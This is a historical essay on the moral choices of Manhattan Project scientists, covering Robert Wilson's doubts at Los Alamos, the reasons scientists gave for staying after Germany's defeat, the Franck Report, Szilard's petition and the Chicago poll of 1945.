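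Not everyone who stayed out of the project objected to it. Rabi mostly wanted to work on radar, and many physicists were never invited. Because of secrecy, some who were invited had to answer before they knew exactly what the project was.

The physicists who went to Los Alamos were therefore already a selected group. Many had qualms, as Rotblat did, but had found a strong enough reason to set them aside, and for a large number that reason was Germany. It is unsurprising that few left while they still feared Germany, but harder to explain why almost none left once that fear was gone.

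## Robert Wilson and the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos

Early in 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson asked why Los Alamos was still building a bomb when Germany was about to lose the war, but he kept working on the bomb. Rotblat had worked in Wilson's cyclotron group, and both men had similar doubts before they joined the project to deter Germany. Wilson's case is therefore useful for studying why a scientist with strong moral doubts stayed at Los Alamos.

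### From pacifism to Los Alamos

Wilson had a Quaker background and was a graduate student in Berkeley when war broke out in Europe. Like most students there, he thought the war was evil and would only enrich munitions makers. He recalled in *The Conscience of a Physicist* (1970) that he had believed pacifism was the right course, however good the case against Hitler might seem.

Wilson finished his doctoral thesis in 1940 and then led a team of about twenty at Princeton trying to separate uranium isotopes. In Jon Else's 1980 film *The Day After Trinity*, he said he had caught a "patriotic fever" and would have done anything necessary to get on with the war.

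Wilson also recruited others, including Richard Feynman, a doctoral student who later won the Nobel Prize. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave in 1975, Feynman said that he turned Wilson down and went back to his thesis "for about three minutes". Then he began to pace the floor, frightened that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. He went to Wilson's meeting at three that afternoon, and by four he was at a desk doing calculations.

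In 1943 Oppenheimer recruited the whole Princeton team for Los Alamos, and by 1944 Wilson headed the experimental physics division. Wilson had tried to talk politics with Oppenheimer from the start. He wanted to know why the Soviet Union had no part in the project, because he expected terrible problems after the war if the Americans succeeded without the Soviets. Oppenheimer always changed the subject. Wilson later wondered whether Oppenheimer feared being overheard.

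### The meeting on the impact of the gadget

People at Los Alamos called the bomb "the gadget" so that they would not let the real word slip elsewhere. Wilson's group had a reputation for complaining, often about small things such as the lack of sidewalks. He thought this reputation gave them some responsibility to speak up, and he posted notices for a meeting on the impact of the gadget. The title was a joke about the solemn Princeton lectures on the impact of one thing on another.

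Wilson described the meeting to the historian of science Owen Gingerich in 1982, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Oppenheimer called Wilson in beforehand and warned that the meeting would get him into trouble with Army intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people, among them the theoretical physicist Victor Weisskopf, gathered in the cold cyclotron building to discuss why they should continue the work. Wilson could not give an exact date but thought the meeting took place between January and April 1945, when they were confident that Germany would lose.

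Oppenheimer did come, and he dominated the discussion. By the end, the group generally agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Lamperti writes that Oppenheimer attended most such meetings and argued that the work should go on even after Germany's defeat. Wilson let himself be persuaded, probably in part because he admired Oppenheimer. He had been Oppenheimer's student, thought of him as a hero and said he always felt about a foot taller in his company.

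### Whether the world had to see the bomb

Oppenheimer based his argument on the conference that would found the United Nations, due to open in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. If nobody had demonstrated the bomb by then, the delegates would design the post-war peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. Other countries could repeat Los Alamos's work and would eventually build their own bombs, but until then the Army might keep the weapon secret. The scientists found this easy to believe because they had quarrelled with security officers throughout the project. A dramatic demonstration would make the bomb public, and governments could then work out how to control the danger.

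Wilson described this argument from memory 37 years later, but Oppenheimer recounted a version of it in a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945, within months of the war's end. In the speech, which the laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he recalled people saying of atomic weapons that "the threat of their unrealized possibility" should not hang over the world, and that nations would be readier to deal with them while the horrors of the war were fresh.

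The scientists had good reason to believe that the bomb would spread, since the knowledge behind it would have survived even if Los Alamos had stopped work. In the *Phillip Morrison Interview* (1999), the physicist Philip Morrison, another of Oppenheimer's students, recalled that he and his fellow graduate students at Berkeley had sketched a crude bomb on a blackboard within a week or two of hearing about fission. By 1940, he said, at least five or six countries had official committees studying the subject.

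The timetable was much weaker. In *Hiroshima*, his 1983 memoir of working at Los Alamos as a young theorist, Paul Olum wrote that the laboratory did not have enough fissile material for a bomb until the middle of 1945. The delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test. They founded the organisation without knowing about the bomb, which Oppenheimer had said should not happen. A division head such as Wilson could probably have foreseen in the spring that a demonstration would come too late.

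The group's beliefs were also contradictory, because they did not trust the Army to tell the world about the bomb but relied on it to demonstrate the bomb harmlessly. Nobody had promised them a demonstration, and once the weapon existed they would have no say in what happened to it. Oppenheimer may not have had the same kind of demonstration in mind as Wilson. According to Lamperti, he argued that the bomb had to be used publicly, which could include dropping it on a city. Wilson often told him that it should explode in an uninhabited place instead. Olum remembered Oppenheimer as one of the strongest supporters of using it on a city, and in June Oppenheimer and three other physicists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

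Given what they knew in early 1945, the scientists had a strong case for telling other governments about the bomb and a weaker case for finishing it. The government could have told the delegates that a chain reaction had worked in Chicago and that a bomb was probably feasible, but nobody at the meeting seems to have considered pressing for that first. An explosion would certainly have impressed people more than a report, but the scientists could only hope that seeing the bomb would lead nations to control it. Oppenheimer's younger brother Frank, also a physicist at Los Alamos, said in *The Day after Trinity* that they had all shared this hope during the war. They had thought that a weapon so powerful, with no manufacturers yet lobbying for it, would change the way nations talked about war. Instead, he said, everybody came to regard it as "just another weapon".

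The new argument also did not depend on events in Europe. The need to show the world what a bomb could do would last until somebody had built one.

### What Wilson said later

After the test on 16 July, people at Los Alamos celebrated. Feynman sat on the end of a jeep beating drums, and noticed Wilson moping. "It's a terrible thing that we made," Wilson said. Feynman reminded him that Wilson had started it and got the rest of them into it. When the news of Hiroshima came three weeks later, Wilson felt so ill he thought he would vomit. He gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and never worked on nuclear weapons again.

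At first, Wilson expressed no regret in public about staying. In *Co-operation or Chaos?*, an article that the *New Zealand Listener* reprinted in March 1946, he wrote that the men who built the bomb were "horrified at the possibilities of its misuse". He said they had worked on it to free the world from fear of aggressive nations, not to give the United States "a great club". He was arguing for international control, and saying that he should have left would not have helped him persuade anyone. But the article is useful evidence about the meetings, because he wrote that scientists had begun to organise before the test, at first a handful, then 50 and eventually about 500.

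By 1970 Wilson's view had changed. In an essay from that year, quoted by Lamperti, he wondered why Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the war. "The thought never occurred" to him, he wrote, and as far as he knew, none of his friends had raised it either. He wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos to leave, and added, "I regret now that I did not do so." He was evidently still unaware that Rotblat had left.

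Ten years later he told Else's film crew that "nobody slowed up a bit" after Germany surrendered and that stopping "was not in the air". His wife, Jane, remembered him being so euphoric at the party that night that he threw garbage cans around. In remarks in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he said he had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". He would have liked to believe that he would have "stopped, taken stock, thought it all over" and walked away.

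In his 1970 essay, Wilson wrote that neither he nor his friends had thought about stopping, but in the 1982 interview he said he had called a meeting of about twenty people to ask why they were continuing. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Most likely, he was describing two different moments. The meeting took place before Germany surrendered and ended with an agreement to carry on. By the time of the surrender in May, Wilson had already answered the question to his satisfaction, and he did not ask it again. In 1982 he called the group's conclusion a rationalization. He may also have remembered a general discussion of the bomb's future as a sharper debate about quitting, because by then he wished there had been one. The 1946 article confirms that scientists met before the test to consider the social effects of their work, but Wilson did not write there that anyone had proposed stopping.

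Wilson had thought about the morality of the bomb since before the war. He raised it with his director, accepted an answer with serious gaps and went back to work. On either explanation, his case does not support the idea that scientists stayed because nobody had considered the question.

### The reasons for staying

Rotblat wondered for the rest of his life why so few others had left. In his 1985 essay, he listed the reasons he had heard from colleagues, some before he asked to leave and some much later. Several of these reasons match what individual scientists said about themselves.

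The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". Scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Olum gave a similar explanation. He had joined because of Germany, but neither he nor anyone he knew considered leaving when it surrendered. He believed the main reason was that scientists in the middle of an extraordinary project wanted to see the results. The work was essentially done by April, "so why not see it through?" He admitted that this was nothing to be especially proud of.

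Oppenheimer was less apologetic about curiosity. In his November speech he listed motives people had given, including fear of an enemy bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure, and said he had probably voiced them all himself. The real reason, he said, was that the work had been "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist," he said, "you cannot stop such a thing." Later, speaking of the hydrogen bomb, he called this kind of attraction "technically sweet". His claim that scientists could not stop may have described how many of his listeners felt, but it was not true of all scientists, since Rotblat had stopped and Rabi and Meitner had declined to start.

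Other colleagues told Rotblat that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Robert Krohn, a young physicist at Los Alamos, made the same argument in Else's film. He said that troops waiting to land on the beaches of Japan expected enormous casualties, and "those people were happy for the bomb, believe me." Olum also saw the strength of this argument. He recalled an estimate by General Marshall of 500,000 to a million American casualties, a figure that historians dispute. Soldiers would have to carry out the invasion, and he did not think the scientists had any right to tell the government to invade instead of using the bomb.

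Saving lives was a better reason to stay than curiosity, and the only one on Rotblat's list that gave the bomb a new military purpose after Germany's defeat. But the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos for this reason could not check it, and had to take the government's word that the choice lay between the bomb and an invasion. Olum acknowledged that they did not know whether Japan was about to collapse. Morrison, who went to Japan soon after the surrender, found that the Japanese had been "very close to the end of their rope", with no fuel and little else.

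A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat named nobody in this group, and Olum, Feynman and Morrison did not give this as their own reason for staying. The motive may still have been common, because few people volunteer such a reason for helping to build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since most of the country's leading physicists worked on the project and a young scientist would later depend on them for jobs and references.

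Rotblat thought all of these people were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were "quite content" to let other people choose what to do with the results. Feynman came close to this position. The mathematician John von Neumann told him on Sunday walks in the canyons near Los Alamos that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in." Feynman said this advice had given him a "powerful sense of social irresponsibility" and made him happy ever since. But he was entertaining an audience, and he had joined the project out of a sense of responsibility, so treating the joke as his whole view would be unfair.

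Morrison left decisions to others for a reason that Rotblat did not list. He felt like a soldier who had "enlisted for the duration". But at meetings of the committees that chose targets, where he answered technical questions, he kept urging that the United States warn the Japanese and explain the weapon before using it. The officers replied that a warning would make every aircraft involved a target. Morrison had not expected them to listen, and he later went to the Pacific island of Tinian to help assemble the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb.

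### Feynman's failure to think again

In his own account, Feynman gives no reason for staying. He ran a group of young soldiers with engineering skills who calculated the bomb's energy on IBM punched-card machines. At first the Army didn't tell them what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. Then Oppenheimer, at Feynman's request, got permission for a lecture explaining their work. The soldiers were thrilled to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They began inventing better methods and working at night, and solved nine problems in the next three months.

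Shortly before the test, the theorist Robert Christy asked for the results on the final design within about a month. Feynman wrote the challenge on the blackboard, and his team volunteered for double shifts. His wife died while they were working on it. When he came back and tried to find out what they were doing, they told him to get out and let them finish. This rush probably took place after Germany surrendered. Learning the purpose of the work had made the team far more productive, but Feynman did not describe any of them, including himself, asking whether that purpose had changed.

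Richard Feynman said in 1975 that "we started for a good reason", and that the work then became a pleasure and an excitement. He added, "And you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." He judged himself more severely in the BBC's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), where he said it was immoral of him to forget why he had joined. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him that he had to reconsider.

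Feynman's self-criticism is narrower than Wilson's. He faulted himself for not making a decision, and did not say that he should have left. If he had thought about it in May 1945, he might have decided to stay for the sake of the soldiers in the Pacific, and this would have been consistent with what he said in 1981. His criticism is more useful than a charge of having stayed too long because it applies to anyone who takes on dangerous work for a reason that may expire.

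### Regret about building and regret about use

Scientists' later statements about the bomb are easy to misread because many regretted only one or two of three things: starting it, continuing after Germany's defeat, and dropping it on cities. Frank Oppenheimer did not feel he should have refused to build it, since the worry about fascism had been valid. But he thought it would have been good to stop "a little sooner, maybe after VE day", and certainly never to have used it on a city, let alone twice. Olum still believed in 1983 that there had been no choice about starting. He had hoped for a demonstration, though he conceded that Japan might not have surrendered without Hiroshima. He called dropping a second bomb three days later "unconscionable" because it gave the Japanese no time to find out what had happened and respond.

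The most famous expression of guilt comes from Oppenheimer (1948), who wrote in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, the text of a 1947 lecture, that in some crude sense "the physicists have known sin". He had just said that physicists felt an intimate responsibility for suggesting and achieving atomic weapons, and that the weapons "as they were in fact used" had exposed the evil of modern war. The sin could therefore be making the weapons, using them or both. Time's *Expiation* reported the remarks as a frank admission of science's sense of guilt. But Oppenheimer did not say that the physicists should have stopped, and later in the lecture he said that a scientist's true responsibility was to "the integrity and vigor of his science" and that taking responsibility for its results had never been very effective.

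Some of his former colleagues were furious all the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who got to know many of them after the war, said in Else's film that they thought Oppenheimer had "no right to weep in public for us". They believed they had done honest technical work to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons. Dyson did not name them, so we cannot tell how many there were or whether they would have defended destroying Nagasaki as well as building the bomb.

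Edward Teller, one of the Hungarians who helped bring about Einstein's letter, defended the project on other grounds. He told the Academy of Achievement that the scientists had feared the Nazis but had in fact ensured that the United States, not the Soviet Union, had "the first words to say in the atomic age". This is still the race argument, with the Soviet Union in place of Nazi Germany. Teller weakened it somewhat by saying that the Soviets needed only four more years to catch up once American success had shown that a bomb was possible.

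None of these scientists, including Wilson, said it had been wrong to begin the project while Germany might be building a bomb. Their regrets were about what came after that danger had passed.

### The limits of late testimony

Most of these statements were made 25 years or more after the war, and people can misremember the circumstances of an event as well as its date. In 1999 Morrison told his interviewer that he had heard about fission in January 1940. He explained that the war had begun four months earlier, so nobody could think of anything except how to use the discovery as a weapon. A few minutes later he realised that it had been January 1939. He may well have been right about the blackboard sketch, but he had attributed the students' mood to a war that had not yet begun.

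Scientists' motives are harder still to recover, because nobody can check them against a calendar. By the time Olum wrote his memoir, he was campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that year he collected 70 signatures for a disarmament petition at a Los Alamos reunion. Teller had spent decades arguing for a stronger arsenal. Each man's account of 1945 fits his later politics. In November 1945, only three months after his listeners had finished the work, Oppenheimer warned them that "what people say of their motives is not adequate".

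Wilson, Feynman and Olum all said later that Germany's defeat had not made them reconsider. They were probably telling the truth, since the admission was embarrassing and they had nothing to gain by inventing it. However, all three had come to Los Alamos from the same Princeton project, where Wilson had recruited Feynman, and Olum was Feynman's friend and assistant. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the rest of the laboratory than the same testimony from three unconnected people would be. At least one colleague did connect the bomb with Hitler. According to Word and Silence, the physicist Emilio Segrè reacted to the news of Hitler's death by saying, "We have been too late."

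Such accounts also cannot show how common each reason was. Rotblat did not say how many people he had asked, and he had left Los Alamos before Germany surrendered. Most of the scientists who worked there never published a memoir or gave an interview, and those who felt no regret had less reason to. The evidence from the Met Lab in Chicago is better in this respect, because scientists there put their objections in writing before Hiroshima.

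## The Franck Report and the Chicago petition

In June and July 1945, scientists at the Met Lab sent Washington written objections to a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Most of them wanted the government to take another step before using the bomb, such as publishing its surrender terms or demonstrating the bomb to other nations. A small minority wanted the government to rule out using the bomb in the war.

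### Why the protest began in Chicago

By 1945 the Met Lab had largely finished its main job, showing that reactors could run and produce plutonium. Its scientists therefore had time to think, and Michael Krepon suggests in Arms Control Wonk (2011) that they also had more distance from colleagues at the busier sites. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) draws the same contrast with Los Alamos, where people were racing to assemble the first bombs.

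The Chicago scientists began thinking about the post-war world well before Germany surrendered. In November 1944 a group that included Enrico Fermi completed a "Prospectus on Nucleonics", a word they coined for the whole field of nuclear science and technology. Eilbert (2025) points out in *Nucleonics* that they hoped for international regulation of atomic weapons but also wanted to develop reactors and nuclear medicine at home. Younger scientists held seminars too. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, so they booked a small room with a large anteroom and talked in the anteroom while pretending to wait their turn.

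Free time was probably not the only cause. Byers suggests that European refugees such as James Franck and Leo Szilard may have trusted governments less than Americans did. But she also notes that many Americans shared their views, and two other Europeans, Fermi and Edward Teller, ended up on the opposite side. Eilbert cautions that much of the history rests on personal papers in the University of Chicago's archives, which Alice Kimball Smith, an early historian of the movement and an editor of its journal, helped to annotate. Personal papers make a protest look like a matter of individual conscience, even when the workplace did as much to produce it.

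Szilard first tried to reach the president. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities and set them off later. Einstein again signed a letter to Roosevelt, this time asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. On the way out, Szilard told his companions that the world would be better off if he and Byrnes had swapped birthplaces and careers.

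On 1 June Byrnes recommended to the Interim Committee that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed. The next day Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, briefed his staff. Atomic Archive says he briefed them on the committee's findings, but Byers thinks he told them that the committee existed and not what it had recommended. The report the scientists then wrote supports her view, since they treated a surprise attack as one possibility among several and did not mention any decision.

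### What the Franck committee argued

Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven. The other members were Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch drafted the secret 16-page paper now called *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, which the committee finished after several days of intense meetings (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945).

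The Franck Report began by saying that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But for five years they had been among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger, and they felt that this gave them a duty to speak. The committee thought that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, as they had in the past, because nuclear weapons were too dangerous.

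Most of their argument was about what would happen after the war. They considered three ways in which the United States might stay safe without an international agreement, and rejected each one:

- **Secrecy.** British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Secrecy would protect the country for no more than a few years.
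- **Control of uranium.** The Western powers held the largest known deposits. But the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land area, and it would be reckless to assume that it had no large reserves.
- **Building more bombs than anyone else.** A country that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and it could hide bombs in American cities in advance. The only protection would be to scatter the country's industry and the population of its large cities.

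The committee estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The first estimate was very accurate, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

International control was therefore the main objective, and the committee judged the use of the bomb by its effect on the chances of an agreement. Other countries would hardly trust the United States to help abolish a weapon it had built in secret and released without warning. The committee proposed a demonstration "on the desert or a barren island" before representatives of the United Nations. Afterwards the United States could tell the world that it had possessed such a weapon and had chosen not to use it.

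Besides proposing a demonstration, the Franck Report made a second argument, for the case in which no international agreement was possible. An arms race would then begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, it argued, so the country should keep the bomb secret for as long as it could and build up its lead. Even a harmless demonstration might then be a mistake. This gave officials who distrusted the Soviet Union a reason not to bomb Japan. The argument assumed that the Soviets did not know what the Americans were doing, but Klaus Fuchs was already passing them information from Los Alamos.

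The committee also left room for bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, argues that historians have wrongly treated the report as total opposition to the bomb, and that its case for a demonstration was "tactical, not ethical". He is right that the report did not oppose all use of the bomb, but "not ethical" goes slightly too far. The committee also wrote of "wholesale destruction of civilian life" and compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Still, the committee was addressing officials who wanted to win a war, and it chose arguments about American interests that they might accept.

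### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of the city, and he had to leave it with one of Stimson's assistants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note criticising the report for not mentioning the "probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb shortened the war. He also thought that, unless the United States used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

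The first criticism was wrong, because the committee had written that the loss of trust abroad might outweigh the American lives saved. In the second, Compton overlooked that the committee's proposed demonstration was meant to give the world such a warning. Byers reads the note as an attempt to weaken the report's effect before Stimson saw it. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, is more generous to Compton, who raised doubts about the report but urged Stimson to study it.

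The government referred the question to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, whose four members were Compton, Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Their reply, *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), is about a page long and went out on 16 June, five days after the Franck committee finished.

The panel members reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once and thought this would also help prevent future wars. The panel sided with the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon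 beforehand.

The panel and the Franck committee judged the demonstration by different standards. The panel asked whether it would make Japan surrender. The Franck committee mainly wanted to preserve the trust needed for an agreement with other countries, and doubted that the first few bombs would make Japan surrender however the Army used them. The panel claimed that military use might improve international relations, but did not answer the committee's argument about trust. Its claim was close to what Oppenheimer had told his staff at Los Alamos.

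The panel members ended with a disclaimer much like the Franck committee's, saying they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power. If they meant this, they should have been less confident that there was no acceptable alternative. In their defence, the government had asked them directly for advice on the bomb's first use, and they could hardly have refused to answer. They were also less united than their report suggests. Compton later wrote that Lawrence had been reluctant and that the others had persuaded him.

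Nobody, including the Franck committee, had worked out a demonstration in any detail. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that the project's scientists worked hard to make the bomb deadlier but made no technical effort to find out how it might end the war without bloodshed. The panel could therefore say truthfully that it had no convincing demonstration to propose.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation of early use and, following part of the panel's advice, suggested that Truman tell Stalin about the project at their coming conference. Five days later Stimson's adviser George Harrison sent him a summary of the Franck committee's main arguments. Kirstein objects that Harrison made the committee sound opposed to any use of the bomb against any country. Even so, the substance of the argument reached the secretary of war, whether or not he read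 the report.

One official, Ralph Bard, dissented. Bard was under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, and on 27 June he wrote that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning to preserve its reputation as a "great humanitarian nation". The government did not change its plan.

### Szilard's petition

After the report failed, Szilard appealed to the president again, on moral grounds. In his first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that American bombers were already using methods in Japan that Americans had condemned a few years earlier when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this version.

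Szilard sent copies of the petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and explained his purpose in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945). He admitted that the petition was unlikely to change events, but thought it important for scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record". Many Americans, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protesting would have put their lives at risk. The scientists could speak "without incurring any such risks", though they might displease the people in charge.

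On the same day, Groves sought evidence against Szilard by asking Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in 1943 (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*; Groves, 1945). If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had "rather a bee in his bonnet" about the international consequences of the work, but that his security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Groves never charged Szilard.

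Szilard then softened the petition to win more support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he removed the comparison with German bombing and the phrase about annihilating cities. He kept a warning that a nation which first used atomic bombs for destruction might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and added that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American and foreign cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

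Compton said that Szilard had first asked for no use of the bomb at all and that his colleagues had forced him to accept its use under certain conditions. Kirstein disputes this because the first version already allowed the United States to reconsider if Japan rejected published surrender terms. The text partly supports both accounts. Szilard left that possibility open in the body of the 3 July petition, but in the closing request he asked the president, without conditions, to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". In the final version, he included the condition in the request itself, asking that the United States not use the bomb unless it had made its terms public in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused.

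This was a modest demand. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have claimed to have met the condition, though the Allies had not mentioned the atomic bomb or the future of the emperor, which mattered greatly to the Japanese.

Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final petition, though accounts of the number vary widely. The signatures were on nine separate copies, which made them easy to miscount, and Szilard usually reported 67. Kirstein counts 157 signatures in support of all the petitions at the different sites, and later writers have sometimes given a similar total for the Chicago petition alone. The 70 included Eugene Wigner, the chemist Robert Mulliken and many junior chemists, biologists and research assistants. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, which had opposed a surprise attack in June,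 only Szilard and Nickson signed the July petition.

The signers also disagreed among themselves. Szilard told Compton that some favoured early use of the bomb, because other countries might become suspicious if the United States seemed to be hiding it. Szilard later moved away from the Franck committee's views. In 1960 he said that a demonstration had never been the real issue, and that forcing Japan to surrender by threatening violence was "just as immoral" as using it. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

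At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed a version with a new final paragraph asking the government to give convincing warnings that a new weapon would follow if Japan refused to surrender. Others there also signed before military officials stopped the petition from circulating. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the officials argued that the petition was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

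Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, made a similar complaint in a "counterpetition". They claimed to speak for people with "sons and daughters in the foxholes and warships of the Pacific", and predicted that future generations would see the bomb as an ordinary weapon. In a separate letter to Compton, Parker also argued that using the bomb would help tame the Soviet Union.

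### Teller's refusal

The petition made almost no progress at Los Alamos. Szilard asked Edward Teller to circulate it, and Teller declined in a letter that is unusually frank for a document written at the time. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He said he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and would not pretend he had done so out of duty.

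He gave two reasons for doing nothing. He did not believe that nations could outlaw a single weapon, so he thought the only hope was to make people understand that the next war would be fatal. For that purpose, "actual combat use might even be the best thing." He also thought that happening to build the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide how it was used, and that they should press for an end to secrecy and let the public decide.

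Teller added that if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, he would "quit working", according to the text published by Atomic Archive. Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working" instead. "Quit" is more likely, since Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work. If so, he was prepared to leave on principle but not to protest from inside.

Decades later Teller gave an interviewer a different explanation. He said Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by telling him that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle in it, and he was ashamed of having given in. Oppenheimer did oppose the petition, and Kirstein credits him with stopping it at Los Alamos. But in 1945 Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of his refusal letter with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points".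 Oppenheimer may well have influenced him, but Teller made a full argument of his own in the letter and expressed no reluctance.

### How the petition was kept from Truman

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's deputies, who passed it to Groves. On 25 July the War Department ordered the Army Air Forces to drop the first bomb as soon after 3 August as the weather allowed. Groves did not send the petition to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Burr writes that Truman, who had already left for Europe when Szilard finished collecting signatures, never saw the petition.

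Project officials later drew up lists that classed each signer as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. The museum says that few signers went on to work in the weapons industry, because some could not get security clearance and others still objected to the work. Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge. The lists do show that officials were watching the signers, and that Szilard had been too optimistic when he told them there was no risk.

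### The poll and its opposite readings

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of his laboratory thought, so he asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to hold a poll. Section chiefs showed the questions to members of their groups, who each put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled. In the transcription of his memo, the date of the vote is Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely, because the bookseller Ptak (2008) places the poll before the first bomb test.

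These are the five options and the counts from *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945):

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way that is "from the military point of view most effective" in making Japan surrender quickly, at the lowest cost in American forces' lives. | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then offer another chance to surrender before making full use of the weapon. | 69 | 46% |
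| 3. Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then offer another chance to surrender before full use. | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate their power in a public experiment. | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the development as secret as possible "and refrain from using them in this war". | 3 | 2% |

Both supporters and opponents of the bombing could find a majority in these numbers. The first three options, which all allowed full military use if Japan did not surrender, received 131 votes, or 87%. Gizmodo quotes Ptak giving 87% as one reading and remarking that the results seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them. The three options that included a demonstration received 124 votes, or 83%. This is probably the source of Greg Mitchell's claim in *On July 4, 1945* (2025) that over 80% of the scientists favoured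 "a demonstration shot only". "Only" is wrong, because just 16 people chose a demonstration with no military use to follow.

How to interpret the poll depends largely on what the 69 people who chose "a military demonstration in Japan" meant. Some may have pictured a bomb on a naval base or an empty stretch of coast. But an official could also have described Hiroshima as a military demonstration, and Nagasaki three days later as the full use that followed. Daniels did not define the phrase, and nobody can now know what the voters had in mind.

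The safest conclusion is that 85% of the voters preferred an alternative to immediate use in whatever way the military thought best, and only 13% wanted no military use during the war. The first figure weakens Nichols's claim that the "more informed individuals" at the Met Lab supported the government's plans, and the second shows why Szilard had trouble collecting signatures for his first draft.

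### Why the protest failed

Historians disagree about how Truman came to use the bomb, but on either main account the Franck committee finished its report after the important choice, and Szilard completed his petition the day after the first test. Some believe that Truman settled on using the bomb on 1 June, after meeting Byrnes, and Stimson's diary suggests that he had decided by 6 June. Others doubt that he made a separate decision at all. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, describes Truman's choice as a decision "not to override previous plans".

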